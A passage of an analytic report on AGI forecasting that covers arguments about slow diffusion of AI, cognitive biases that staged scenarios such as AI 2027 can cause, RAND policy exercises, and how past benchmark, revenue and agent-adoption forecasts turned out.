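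Marcus can cite the 37-point difference as evidence that the software around a model matters. That makes the 99.9% result poor evidence that scaling alone will lead to AGI, though it can still support forecasts about whole systems. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Slow use of capable systems

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a long delay before AI has transformative effects, even if capability improves quickly. In later slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says these effects will unfold "over decades." Evidence from benchmarks can't settle their argument because it is about the gap between capability, deployment and effect.

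The main precedent in *AI as Normal Technology* is electrification. According to a summary with the same title, inventors had electric motors in the 1880s, but factories didn't become much more productive until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor and owners could arrange the floor around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

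Sarma and colleagues list similar obstacles for AI: regulation, a shortage of robots and factories, opposition from workers, and the cost of reorganising a business. Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first, because staff spend time on new procedures before these bring benefits, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Unreliable agents add to the delay, since a bank can't redesign its loan department around software that breaks rules on one task in ten.

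Companies can adopt AI software without new buildings. A company can give its whole staff a chatbot in an afternoon, and the product improves every few months without anyone replacing a machine. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that instant access is different from integration, which still takes time. A hospital may give every doctor a chatbot this week but need years to decide which diagnoses it may make.

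Data from the US Census Bureau suggest that adoption is quick by historical standards but far from instant. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on an unchanged survey question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If that pace of six percentage points a year held, half of firms would use AI after another 4.7 years. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster. If AI followed such a curve at the same underlying rate, it would reach half of firms in 3.4 years and 90% in about nine.

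These projections rest on only two data points. The survey also counts a corner shop and a large bank as one firm each, so if large firms adopt sooner, the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher than 22%. But a firm may count as a user if a few employees draft emails with a chatbot, which is closer to replacing one tool than to reorganizing the firm's work.

Evidence on effects is thin and points in both directions. According to Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, Marcus cites a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that found limited productivity gains so far. But the J-curve predicts small early gains whether the eventual effect arrives in five years or in 40, so this finding doesn't distinguish well between the two views. The decline that Dominski and colleagues found among workers under 30 in more exposed occupations would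 be an unusually early effect if AI caused it.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the word "normal" because Narayanan still seems to expect a gradual path to systems much like AGI within a few decades, which could replace people in much of their work. That would be a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution, when machines replaced muscle but people still did the thinking. If this reading is right, Narayanan and AGI forecasters disagree largely about speed, which still matters a great deal to people who must retrain workers or write laws.

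The diffusion argument is weakest for AI research. An AI company that uses agents to develop its next model doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators, or even sell the agents. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed concerns this kind of internal use. Slow adoption elsewhere could still limit the revenue that pays for chips, but it doesn't prevent capability from increasing rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the economy and the AI Futures Project's early dates for automated research could therefore both be right.

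### What would change each side's mind

A robot controlled by a language model that could tidy homes it had never seen, without constant help, would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. His case would be stronger if JEPA systems learned such work from much less data, or if language-model robots still failed at it after several more years of heavy investment. More success at coding would be weak evidence against his view, since he already accepts that LLMs can write code.

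Marcus's view is harder to test fairly, because he can credit any successful agent to the conventional software around its model. Researchers could run the same model with minimal and elaborate versions of that software, on unfamiliar tasks, and measure how often it makes serious mistakes. If the minimal version became as reliable as the elaborate one, Marcus should concede that the added rules were unnecessary. People who expect scaling alone to produce AGI should concede that they were wrong if several generations of larger models brought no improvement without new rules. Karpathy's ten-year estimate would be too long if companies could soon leave agents in ordinary jobs for months, correct them as they would a new colleague, and see the corrections last.

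Narayanan and Kapoor should expect shorter delays if banks and hospitals begin to reorganise their work around agents within two or three years of release, and productivity in those industries then rises sharply. A jump in how many firms have chatbot subscriptions would not be enough. Their opponents should change their minds if reliable agents that cost less than staff have been on sale for five years without a clear effect on employment or output. Nobody can run that second test until such agents have been on sale for five years.

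## How staged descriptions change confidence

Two forecasters can agree about the trends, the models and the objections and still give different probabilities because only one of them thinks of AI as passing through stages. The stages give her a path from today's systems to AGI, which can affect her confidence even if it adds no new evidence. Psychologists have studied this kind of effect since the 1970s, with questions about elections, floods, illness and diplomacy. None of the experiments described here used an AI stage scheme, so they suggest how one could mislead or help a forecaster but can't show by how much.

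### What the experiments found

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether an outcome seems more likely when people read about a possible cause. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some people estimated how likely an outcome was, and others estimated how likely it was that a similar outcome and a cause would both occur. The figures are geometric means of these estimates.

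| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries break off relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

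An outcome with a particular cause can't be more likely than the outcome itself, which could also happen in other ways. But the people who read about the cause gave the higher estimate every time, and their estimate for the diplomatic break was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than to judge the chance of both. Someone who thinks an invasion of Poland would probably end diplomatic relations starts from that high figure and doesn't lower it enough for how unlikely the invasion is.

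A more charitable interpretation is that the forecasters who read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't thought of, and raised their estimates for a good reason. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The two groups can't both have been right on average, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. A stage scheme could likewise make a forecaster overconfident, or remind her of a real route to AGI that she had overlooked.

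Tversky and Kahneman also gave people both versions at once, which removes this excuse. In one problem, a health survey had selected a Mr F. at random from the men of British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58% judged "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" more probable than "he has had a heart attack". Another group was asked about Mr F. having had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. being over 55, and only 29% made the same mistake. The individual events were as likely as before, so the link between age and heart attacks must have caused much of the error.

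Some staged descriptions of AI include such links and others don't. In the scenario *AI 2027*, automated programmers speed up the research that produces the next stage, while OpenAI's five levels are only a list. If the effect carries over to AI, the scenario should raise people's confidence more than the list does.

The size of the effect also depends on the subject. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these percentages don't show how often people make them in everyday life. Their best-known problem concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Critics blamed the wording, since "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer asked people how many of 200 women like Linda would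 fit each description, and the error disappeared when the same people answered both questions.

Hertwig then ran a joint study with Kahneman, who disagreed with him, and with Barbara Mellers as the neutral arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) examined whether counts and clearer wording remove the error. FORRT's replication catalogue, in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, lists one later attempt to repeat the study, which had 1,032 participants and a mixed result. The error persisted for Linda, and ambiguous wording did not explain it, but the error did not appear for a second character, James. Whether a detailed AI scenario produces the error may therefore depend on how well its details seem to fit together.

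Imagining an outcome can also make people think it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record of wins and losses.

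Some of the students in Carroll's study also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference to how likely they thought it was. This suggests that a vivid picture can make an outcome seem more likely even without an argument for it. Imagining an outcome can also affect decisions. In a 1982 experiment, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance.

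The amount of detail on each side of a forecast also matters. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its cases separately. For example, their estimates for death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes add up to more than their estimate for death from natural causes. Philip Tetlock described a similar problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this, probably because they could take more of the scenarios seriously.

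Stage schemes list the steps towards AGI but not the ways it could fail to arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that there will be no AGI by 2040. Asked separately about a technical plateau, a ban, a war that stops chip production and all other reasons, she might answer 15%, 10%, 10% and 10%, or 45% in total. Since nothing about AI has changed between the two answers, the difference shows how much her forecast depends on which possibilities are listed. The second answer isn't necessarily better, since Tetlock's experts ended up with probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

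### How a stage scheme could change a forecast

Someone who has seen chatbots, reasoning models and agents arrive in order may come to see AGI as the inevitable next stage. This raises her confidence without showing whether current methods can get there, which is close to the first-step fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour a plan's success, which needs a series of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways. If twelve independent obstacles each have a 5% chance of stopping a project, there is a 46% chance that at least one will, even though each alone seems too unlikely to include in the scenario.

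The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* shows how a path can seem more certain than its authors think it is. They explain that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland and their co-authors describe the scenario as "something like our mode". The most likely year can still be unlikely. Take an invented forecaster with these probabilities:

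| Year of arrival | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 13% | 28% |
| 2029 | 11% | 39% |
| 2030 | 9% | 48% |
| 2031 | 7% | 55% |

Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2031. If she writes one detailed story, 2027 is a natural year to choose, even though she gives the milestone a 15% chance of arriving then. A reader who follows the story month by month could easily end up more confident in 2027 than she is. Experiments have tested how linked details affect probability judgments in general, but the effect on readers of *AI 2027* is an inference.

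Product launches can also make people too confident that a stage has arrived. In late January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, attracted wide attention. Security researchers discovered that its databases were exposed and that people were directing most of the activity. Sarma and colleagues cite it as a case in which talk about agents went beyond the evidence. Anyone who took Moltbook as proof that independent agents had arrived would have counted the time to the next stage from too early a date. Carroll's results make this effect of launches plausible, since watching a product makes a future full of agents easier to imagine. But his students imagined outcomes without seeing a product, so this link is inferred too.

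Dates for past stages are another source of error, because they tempt people to assume that the next transition will take as long as the last. The dates that Dominski and colleagues gave for their AI stages show how badly this can work:

| Stage | Release | Months since the previous release | Months from release to wide use at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | November 2022 | – | 4 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | 22 | 4 |
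| AI agents | May 2025 | 8 | 8 |

On these dates, chatbots and reasoning models each took four months to reach wide use. Someone extrapolating from that in May 2025 would have expected agents to do so by September, but they took until January 2026. The intervals between releases are even less helpful for prediction. The previous two were 22 and eight months. If the next stage took 22 months, it would arrive in March 2027, and if it took eight, it would have arrived in January 2026. If the interval shrank by the same proportion again, the next stage would have arrived by about August 2025.

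This error can make a forecast too early or too late. Forecasters who rely on the gap of several decades in factory electrification can date AI's effects too late, and Sarma and colleagues warn decision-makers not to assume that such historical gaps will hold. Tversky and Kahneman describe anchoring, in which a figure that comes to mind can shift a person's estimate towards it even when they don't mean to use it. They did not test this with the lengths of technological stages, so it is an inference that people anchor on those lengths.

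A staged scheme can also lead people to underestimate AI if it assigns an ability to a distant stage and they overlook early forms of that ability. In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders placed their systems at the first of their five levels and put systems that aid invention at the fourth. AlphaFold was already helping biologists by predicting protein structures, but someone who assumed that AI had to reach the levels in order would have expected no help with discoveries until it had advanced three more levels.

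One of Tversky and Kahneman's word puzzles suggests why people might miss such examples. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" to expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The first group's median estimate was 13.4 and the second's was 4.7, even though every word of the first kind is also of the second kind. People can easily think of words ending in "ing", but few search their memory by a word's sixth letter. Similarly, the word "innovator" may make people think of a future robot scientist rather than a specialised program from several years ago. The experiment tested this effect only for words, so applying it to AI stages is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

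Another explanation is that a distant stage seems unlikely because people think of it in abstract terms. Psychologists reported a link between low probability and abstract thinking in 2006, from experiments with 20 and 34 people. According to FORRT's *Seeing the forest when entry is unlikely*, two close replications with 115 and 120 people failed to find it. Even if the link were real, it would only show that unlikely events seem abstract, while this explanation requires the reverse.

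A vague stage name can also keep a forecaster confident after she has been wrong. Suppose she predicted in 2024 that AI would be "building itself" by 2026, and meant that AI would do the research without people. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". She could count that announcement as a success and see no reason to be less confident about her next prediction. A sceptic could use the same vagueness to deny that a correct forecast had come true, and so stay too confident that progress is slow.

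Tversky and Kahneman discuss a related trade-off between precision and safety. A forecast that inflation will be between 3% and 12% is more likely to be right than one of 6% to 9%, but it is less useful. The first range is visibly wide, whereas "AI will build itself" can be just as broad a forecast while sounding as precise as the second. This comparison illustrates the problem but isn't experimental evidence that vague AI labels make forecasters overconfident.

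### Advice in RAND's exercises

Definitions can also change what people think a government should do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND crisis exercise, which Sarma and colleagues date to 2024. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and asked for government support. Participants had to advise the US president on how to respond.

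Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who were more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

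Two participants who define a term differently could respond differently to the same announcement, even if they agree about everything the system can do. One might think the company has a system that can do most office work, expect businesses to take years to adopt it, and recommend a study of the labour market. The other might think the system can do the company's own research and could have a much better successor within months, so he would want the government to act this week.

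The exercises can't show that the definitions caused the different recommendations, because participants used their own definitions. Someone who already saw China as the main danger might have preferred a definition that made coming first decisive. Sarma and colleagues say that recommendations varied "dramatically" with definitions and lead times, but they are describing discussions and did not measure this effect in a controlled experiment.

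RAND could test the effect by randomly giving half the groups in a scenario one definition and half a different one. A consistent difference in their advice would be much stronger evidence. RAND would need quite a few groups, because people in the same room influence one another. Rich Girven, who works on the project, reports that the team has run 52 two-hour exercises across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 people per exercise.

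### Corrections and the evidence for them

Giving each milestone a date and a test would address vague labels and product launches. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners watch for systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. A more exact forecast could be that, by 31 December 2027, a system on general sale will complete at least 16 of 20 unseen three-week projects without help, as judged by an outside body. Neither an impressive demonstration nor 12 completed projects would meet this test.

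The evidence for exact tests is encouraging but limited. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting platforms have strong records on well-specified short-term questions. Those records don't show that the same forecasters will be right about AGI, or that exact wording caused the accuracy, since nobody can properly score vague questions for comparison. Exact tests usually cover less than the idea people care about, and Sarma and colleagues think this tends to make platforms' AGI dates earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions. Developers may also train their systems for a published test. Using several different tests would therefore be safer than using one.

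A forecaster can test how much the stages affect her estimate by making it twice. She first writes down the probability that a milestone will happen by a given date, then works through the stages that could lead to it and estimates the probability again. If the figure rises from, say, 30% to 45%, she should look for the reason. She may have forgotten that automated programmers could speed up research, which would justify some increase. If she can't find anything she had overlooked, the first figure is probably better.

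A survey can measure the effect more cleanly by randomly assigning respondents to see or not see the stage scheme. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points. The comparison would show how much the scheme changes forecasts. To find out which group is more accurate, researchers would need to ask about milestones that can be checked within a few years.

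Tversky and Kahneman's health-survey problem provides evidence that asking for the parts of a forecast separately reduces errors. Students estimated how many men had had a heart attack, and how many had had one and were over 55. These are the shares who gave a higher figure for the second, smaller group:

| Form of the question | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
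| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A version for AI would ask forecasters to imagine 100 futures that fit what they know today. They would then count the futures in which a company has an automated coder by the end of 2028, those in which a company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2029, and those in which both happen. If the third count is larger than either of the others, the forecaster can see the mistake and correct it.

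The improvement would probably be smaller for AI, because the forecaster has to imagine the 100 futures, whereas the men in a health survey are real people who can be counted. Tversky and Kahneman had much less success in removing the error from the Linda problem. Counts also seem to help mainly when people answer both questions, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer's participants did. In the later replication, each person saw only one version, and the error persisted for Linda. A newspaper reader who sees a detailed scenario is in the same position, because nobody has asked her about the outcome alone.

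Statistical training helps only partly. Among advanced Stanford students who had taken statistics, 28% made the error in the first version of the health-survey question, compared with 65% of students without that background. But the professional analysts in Istanbul gave higher estimates to the more detailed outcomes. People with statistical training are better at applying the rule when they can see that it applies, but that isn't obvious when they read a single forecast with a persuasive story.

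Listing ways that a stage might fail to arrive could also help forecasters, but asking them for too many may backfire. In a 1991 experiment, people who recalled six times they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled twelve. The second group found it harder to think of examples, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. A forecaster who struggles to list twelve obstacles to AGI might likewise conclude that there are few. Asking for two or three seems more sensible, although the experiment concerned people's views of themselves rather than their forecasts.

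The remaining correction is to give separate dates for when a system can do something and when people widely use it. A product launch would then not count as both, and forecasts would be more useful because different decisions depend on different dates. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety measures should respond to what systems can do, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have access to it. Governments can base labour and education policies on observed economic effects, which usually give them more time.

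Telling people to keep capability and adoption dates separate may not be enough. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption, but some may have considered it anyway, which is one possible reason for the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour. A survey could check this by asking each person for both a capability date and a date of wide use. Someone who gave 2035 and 2060 would be expecting a 25-year delay, but if she gave only 2060, researchers couldn't tell whether she doubted the technology or expected employers to adopt it slowly.

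## How near-term forecasts have turned out

Researchers, investors and AI companies have made many predictions for dates that have now passed, so these can be checked, unlike a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2040. Most of the carefully recorded predictions were about AI systems' test scores, and they were usually too low. Predictions that people would soon use AI agents widely were often premature. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total employment and economic growth by now, and they have been right.

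### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome. If $p_i$ is her probability for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, her score over $n$ questions is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Here are two possible forecasts for one question:

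| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she thinks an event is 80% likely and says so, her expected score is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. If she says 100%, she can expect a worse 0.20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a score of 0.081 for superforecasters on questions about real-world events, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model in that comparison. A forecaster who always gave a 72% probability to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.08.

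Forecasters can also give a range, such as five to nine hours with 80% confidence. About 80% of outcomes fall inside a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges. Todd, who joined the institute's expert panel in August 2025, counts three of five outcomes inside his ranges. If these were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have three or fewer outcomes inside them 26% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence about his calibration. The count is also provisional, because some of his forecasts run to the end of 2026 or later.

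### Forecasts of test scores

In 2022 the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them were about AI tests, and both groups had thought the results unlikely:

| Test | Probability experts gave to the result | Probability superforecasters gave |
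|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad probabilities, treated as single forecasts, have Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, close to the worst possible score of 1.

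But across all 38 questions, superforecasters and the other group were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

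The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So these forecasters did not underestimate progress in every technology.

Two other sets of forecasts show a similar pattern for AI. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both put too little probability on scores as high as those achieved on the MATH benchmark. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The forecasters underestimated benchmark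 scores but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

More recent forecasts about difficult tests were also low:

| Question | Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | After he joined the panel in August 2025 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
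| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | Before GPT-5.2's result | 33% or 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem | Median AI Impacts respondent: about 2054 | December 2024 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

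Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low. He did not expect a score of 97% until 2030, and most of the panel's forecasts were even lower.

Sources disagree on the LiveCodeBench Pro result. The median expert's forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, cover only the benchmark's "Hard" problems. The institute puts GPT-5.2 at 33% on these, while Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. He may have used a figure for easier problems, since the benchmark's original paper, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, reports 53% for the best model on medium problems and 0% on hard ones. But the match could be a coincidence, and his figure may be a later result on the hard problems. Either way, the experts' forecasts were far too low, since even 33% was more than twice their forecast for 2026 and equal to their forecast for 2030.

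The time horizon forecast is still open. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis of AI predictions, notes that METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in May nearly reached the panel's year-end figure, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, three hours in May would become about seven by the end of December, so the panel's median implied that growth would almost stop. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, which is much closer to the trend.

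The forecast for mathematics may be the largest error. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. If mathematicians confirm it, the median AI Impacts respondent was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. The expert panel's forecast fits the result better, but the panel had answered an easier question. Murphy and colleagues report a median probability of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did expect rapid progress, and Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

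Formal validation could take several years, so this forecast isn't settled. But there is independent evidence that AI has become good at research mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. The best system, which ran GPT-6 Astra inside academic researchers' software, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven. These problems are much smaller than Navier–Stokes, and the experts found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers.

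### Forecasts for a single year

People who followed AI closely and forecast only one year ahead did better. In a survey about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found the median forecasts mostly good:

| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 81% |

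The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, which contradicts any claim that people always underestimate AI.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because some people made their predictions after a large jump in the best score. That score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI reported 24% for its model o3. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3 had already exceeded the median forecast of people who answered before the announcement, a year ahead of the date they were forecasting. Those who answered afterwards only had to predict the rise from 24% to about 40%.

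### Predictions that their makers graded

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares dated predictions from the project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, with what happened. It calculates a pace for each measure, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after the scenario's publication instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

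Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, and the forecasters didn't want these to dominate. The original graph also contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory.

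If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, events that *AI 2027* placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would have come after about 32 months, near the end of 2027. But progress then sped up, and by October 2026 Todd was citing a later estimate of 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It could be both too fast and among the most accurate because most other forecasts were too slow by a larger margin.

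The annual State of AI Report (2026), led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, which its writers later grade. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions. In an earlier analysis that left out the 2025 predictions, they scored 75% on industry and 38% on investment and geopolitics. They find that their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018, for instance, they predicted that access to Asian chip companies would become part of the US–China trade war within a year, but it took several.

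These rates can't show whether the writers are well calibrated, because their predictions don't include probabilities. The writers also deliberately choose unlikely events, since predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but tell readers little. Of their ten predictions from October 2025, two came true, five partly came true and three failed. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* had published an estimate by GPT-5 Pro that 3.1 would come true, so two was not a surprisingly poor result.

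The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) explains the grade for each past prediction, and some of the older grades are generous. In 2021 the writers predicted that small models would match the best result on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. They counted this as a hit because Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% against the leading model's 90.88%. But MaxViT's score was lower and it was about a fifth of the leading model's size, so it met neither condition. Lee notes that the writers now require a prediction to meet all its conditions.

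The last of their nine predictions for the coming year reads only "AGI 2027". Lee considers it impossible to grade because it has no definition.

### Whether 2025 was the year of agents

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The investment firm Radical Ventures expected browser agents to become a hit with consumers that year. *AI 2027* was more cautious. It predicted that personal-assistant agents would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to find users, while specialised coding and research agents would begin to change those professions.

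By the end of 2025, agents were capable at well-defined computer work, scoring 81% on SWE-bench Verified and 72.6% on OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of more than five hours. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July, booked a trip online in a demonstration. But agents were much less dependable outside programming. Radical Ventures blamed low adoption of browser agents mainly on products that "demo well" but didn't work reliably enough for everyday use. Marcus's *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* also concluded that agents were still unreliable.

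Use was even more uneven. By September 2025, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. But OpenAI's Instant Checkout produced poor results in a test with Walmart, which then turned to a chatbot in its own app, Observer (2026) reports. About half of the app's users have tried that chatbot, and their average orders are 35% larger than other people's, though this may be because keen shoppers are more likely to try it. In business, agent adoption was still below 10% in nearly every department, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026).

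| Area | Capability by the end of 2025 | Use by the end of 2025 | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Strong on well-defined tasks | Large and growing fast | Agents wrote nearly all the code in some teams |
| Browsing and shopping | Good demonstrations, poor reliability | Low | Still no major retailer known to make 5% of its online sales this way |
| Other office work | Very uneven | Low in most departments | Fast growth from a small base |
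| Science | Useful for parts of research | Mostly specialists | Several claimed discoveries, with no agreement on their importance |

The prediction was therefore right about what agents could do in programming, and largely right about their use there, but wrong about agents as general workers. The two parts should be scored separately. Suppose a forecaster had given 80% to "programmers will use coding agents widely in 2025" and 80% to "agents will do general office work in many companies in 2025". Her Brier scores would be 0.04 and 0.64. The average, 0.34, is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% to both, and it doesn't show that she was right about programming.

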